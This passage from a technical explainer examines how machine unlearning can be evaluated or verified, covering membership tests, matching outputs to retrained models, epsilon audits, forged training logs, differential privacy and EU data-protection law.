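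The correlation between risk score and distance between weights was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. It would be strongly positive if a lower risk score reliably meant closer weights. With so few models, −0.29 could easily be chance. The amount of training also varied, which can change the distance between weights for reasons unrelated to the membership test. The results therefore don't show that the two measures move in opposite directions, but they are a good reason not to substitute one for the other.

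A developer can also pass a membership test by ruining the model. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, examine U-LiRA, which tests whether an attacker can tell forgotten examples from examples the model never saw. As with MU-Bench's criterion, a network that guesses at random passes. They propose instead to compare the unlearned model's outputs on each example with those of retrained models. Their tests used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models for each comparison.

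### Why can't one stopping time suit every example?

Comparing outputs with retrained models gives each example its own target. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.01 on each of two photographs to be erased. One shows an ordinary cat, and a network retrained without it would have a loss of 0.05 on it, having learned from other cats. The other is unlike anything else in the data, and a network retrained without it would have a loss of 2.5 on it. A method that raises both losses together passes the cat's target long before it reaches the other one.

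Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem, because a developer who hasn't retrained doesn't know where to stop. They tracked individual CIFAR-10 images under SCRUB, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while protecting performance on the retain set. The model's behaviour on different images came closest to that of a retrained model at different times, and further steps made the match worse for many of them. In a blog post about this work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues conclude that no single stopping time works well for all examples. They add that a model trained without the Harry Potter books might still predict some of the books' plainer sentences, because it had learned similar ones elsewhere.

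Georgiev and colleagues use data attribution to predict what the model would output on each example after retraining without the erased data, then fine-tune the model to match those predictions. When they used outputs from real retrained models as targets, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. They found that predicted targets worked nearly as well. However, the predictions required training thousands of models on random subsets of the data, and they leave this compute out of the comparison because the training is done only once.

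The links between examples mattered here too. For forget sets of related images, the predictions had to include how removing each image would change the model's output on the others, as well as on that image itself.

### What can matching outputs leave behind?

Suppose a developer takes a network that has never seen the deleted data and adds to one hidden layer a copy of every signal the original network computed. If every connection out of these copies has zero weight, the outputs don't change for any input. But anyone who reads the hidden layer can recover whatever the original network represented. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this construction to prove that no score based on outputs alone can establish that such information is gone.

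No ordinary training run would produce that network, but ordinary unlearning methods can leave information behind in a similar way. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (2026), Jeon, Jeung and colleagues made a classifier ignore one CIFAR-10 class by changing only its last layer, which took 6.2 seconds. Their network did better on a membership test than five published methods and came second for similarity to the retrained network's outputs, although all its earlier layers were unchanged.

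They then replaced the last layer of several unlearned networks and trained the new layer on 2% of the original data. Networks from three published methods recognised more than 82% of test images from the deleted class, while a network retrained without that class recognised at most 41%. The retrained network could still recognise some of these images because features learned from other classes also help with the missing one.

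Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare each hidden layer with the same layer in several retrained networks. They tested 14 ways of forgetting the digit 3. Almost all reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the methods without a guarantee matched the retrained networks on every internal measure. Some left too much information about the digit, and others removed more than retraining would.

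These experiments removed a whole class or a large group of poisoned images. The effect of a single ordinary photograph on a network is harder to look for because the photograph has no class of its own.

### Would comparing the weights settle it?

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, and a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ possible orders. Rescaling the weights that feed into batch normalisation also leaves the outputs unchanged. A large distance between two sets of weights therefore doesn't mean that the networks behave differently.

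Equal weights aren't enough either if the developer plans to continue training, because the optimiser state can still differ, as it did in the heavy-ball example.

A claim about the distribution of weights doesn't rely on one pair of models. But nobody can estimate a distribution over millions of weights from a few retrained networks, so the claim needs a proof, which depends on the assumptions covered in an earlier section.

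An auditor can still try to refute the claim. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images as candidates for deletion. In each run they trained a network on the other images and a random half of the candidates, then unlearned that half. They then used the resulting network to guess which candidates it had been trained on. If the guesses are much better than chance, $\varepsilon$ can't be small, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on it with 95% confidence. For the certified methods, they made a guess for each of six batches of 750 images instead of for individual images.

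| Method | Guarantee | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the weights, then noisy fine-tuning | Covers this network | About 0 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | None | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | None | 81.5 |
| One-step correction using the Hessian, with added noise | Convex losses only | 142.5 |

The last row is for a certified method used outside its assumptions. The method's proof requires a convex loss, but the network's loss isn't convex. Its bound was higher than those of the methods with no guarantee.

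These large bounds apply to the forget set as a whole. A bound of 80 could come from a tiny leak from each of thousands of images, so it doesn't mean that an attacker could recognise any particular image.

A near-zero lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is weak evidence of erasure. Noisy fine-tuning scored about zero even with a target $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. For one of two simple mechanisms on convex problems, where the audit should be tighter, the lower bound was only about 2.5 when the certified $\varepsilon$ was 10. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, scored 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text. Koloskova also helped develop the noisy fine-tuning method.

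Sarmasarkar and colleagues had to run each procedure dozens of times, so an outsider with one released model and no access to the training code couldn't repeat the audit.

### Can weights or logs prove that an example was absent?

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the final weights alone cannot show whether training used an example, because different data can produce the same weights. In the one-weight model with loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$, a batch containing 1 and 3 has an average gradient of $w-2$, and so does a batch containing 2 and 2. Two runs that differ only in this batch therefore have the same weight at every step.

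Now suppose the owner of the 3 asks for its deletion. The developer could have obtained the same model by training on 2 and 2. If "unlearned" only means that training without the example could have produced these weights, the model already qualifies and the developer doesn't have to do anything.

Real batches rarely match exactly, but large ones come close. The average gradient of a random batch of size $B$ typically deviates from the overall average in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so the gradients of different batches become more alike as $B$ grows. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any permitted error above zero, the probability that one dataset can replace another from the same source approaches 1 as $B$ grows.

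A training log that passes verification doesn't prove that an example was absent. A verifier checks the log by repeating some of its steps, and has to allow small differences because rounding varies between hardware. If two batches give nearly the same update, a log that lists either one can pass.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that the only claim a developer can support is that they ran a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection. This also applies to certified methods, since a theorem about an algorithm is useful only if the developer ran that algorithm.

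Their argument limits what anyone can prove from the weights. They also say that attributing a model's failures to particular examples is ill-defined unless training meets further restrictions. But fixing the training procedure, including how it chooses batches, is enough to define the effect of removing an example. In the one-weight model, deleting the 3 leaves only the 1 in the batch, so the weight moves towards 1 instead of 2. The fixed procedure would never have replaced 1 and 3 with two 2s.

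### How similar do substituted batches look in practice?

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest repetitions of a training step differ. The table gives the largest differences in the weights for a small digit classifier trained in batches of 100.

| Hardware used for the check | Ordinary settings | Deterministic settings |
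|---|---|---|
| Same model of graphics processor | $10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Different model | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

When every example in a batch had to change, published methods for finding substitute batches produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as the differences between honest repetitions at 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a lower-precision format in which honest repetitions differ more, the errors were still about 100 times as large. A verifier who had measured the differences between honest repetitions would catch these substitutions.

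The evidence is weaker for a single example, which is the usual case in a deletion request. The errors ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest differences, although in bfloat16 they were sometimes no larger than those differences. They were smallest for examples that the model already fitted well, because those barely affect the batch's gradient. However, training uses each example once per epoch, so all of those steps would have to pass the check.

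According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and co-workers would accept no error at all. They argue that the computation is deterministic if the verifier has the original seeds, software and hardware, and prove that the existing methods can't produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues agree that accepting no error may be right for high-stakes uses such as medicine, but point out that the original hardware is often unavailable. A verifier who tolerated an error of only $10^{-8}$ would then reject an honest record made on a different processor.

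There are also theoretical reasons to think that good substitutes are rare. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may share a gradient if pixels can take any value, but conjecture that finding one made of valid images may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the share of possible data points that could replace a given one within an error $\epsilon$ by

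$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each data point and $r$ is the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the result. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $d - r = 100$, this is $10^{-100}$. The paper concludes that a random data point would almost never work as a substitute unless someone had engineered the data for the purpose. Exact duplicates are an obvious exception, and datasets often contain them.

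These replies make a checked log much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues' argument implies, but not proof. *zkUnlearner* (2025) goes further by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Thudi and colleagues had warned that verifying the computation isn't enough, because a developer could run it correctly on substituted data. The verifier therefore also needs evidence of where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* includes defences against two published kinds of substitution.

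The replies mostly concern plain SGD. With momentum or Adam, a verifier also needs the buffers at each checked step, or enough of the preceding log to recompute them. With batch normalisation, a substitute batch would have to reproduce the running statistics as well as the gradient. Storing this information makes the log larger, but also gives the verifier more to check.

Even a complete and accurate log covers only the training run it describes. The deleted example may also have influenced the model that training started from, or the developer's choice of settings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues delete an example from their linear classifiers, they also check whether its absence would have changed the strength of the weight penalty or the labels the classifier gave to unlabelled images.

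### Is a bound on influence enough?

Differential privacy limits every example's influence in advance, so nobody has to work out what a particular example did. Suppose an attacker knows that an example was equally likely to have been in or out of the training set. With $\delta = 0$, the attacker can guess which with accuracy of at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Best possible accuracy |
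|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

This limit applies to any test of the outputs, hidden layers or weights, including tests nobody has invented yet. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ it rules out almost nothing, so a developer who claims differential privacy has to give the value of $\varepsilon$.

Removing an example can have little effect on the model trained on one particular dataset even when $\varepsilon$ is large. In the first section, removing one of two identical examples barely changed the final weight, but the effect would have been large without the other copy. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so it must limit the larger effect too.

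For a group of examples, $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the group's size. With $\delta = 0$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for one photograph becomes 2 for a person with 20 photographs. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues cite a result by Sekhari and co-workers that private training gives meaningful bounds for on the order of $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of weights. Leaving out constants, that would be about 50 deletions for 50,000 examples and a million weights.

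Private training rules out ordinary batch normalisation, and its noise lowers accuracy. Even for a single linear layer on pretrained features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy for a certified removal method that adds noise, compared with 96.2% without the noise. An outsider still needs evidence that the developer ran the private algorithm correctly.

Exact deletion doesn't provide this kind of privacy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested an attack on small classifiers from which they had deleted records exactly. The attack did no better than chance when it had access to only the new classifier, but with both the old and new versions it identified a single deleted record almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 out of 1. A developer who publishes both versions as evidence of a deletion could therefore expose the person who asked for it.

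### What does European law require?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended. It has exceptions and doesn't mention trained models, so whether it applies to a model depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data from it or obtain that data through queries is insignificant. Relevant evidence includes resistance to membership inference and reconstruction attacks. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, authorities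 can order corrective measures that may include deleting the model.

Neither text sets a value for $\varepsilon$, requires a match with a retrained model or states that approximate unlearning satisfies a deletion request. The Board's test for anonymity concerns what someone could get out of the model, not what the model would have been without the data. An unlearned model could therefore pass the test and still differ from a model retrained without the data, while a retrained model could fail it if the remaining data contained the same personal details.
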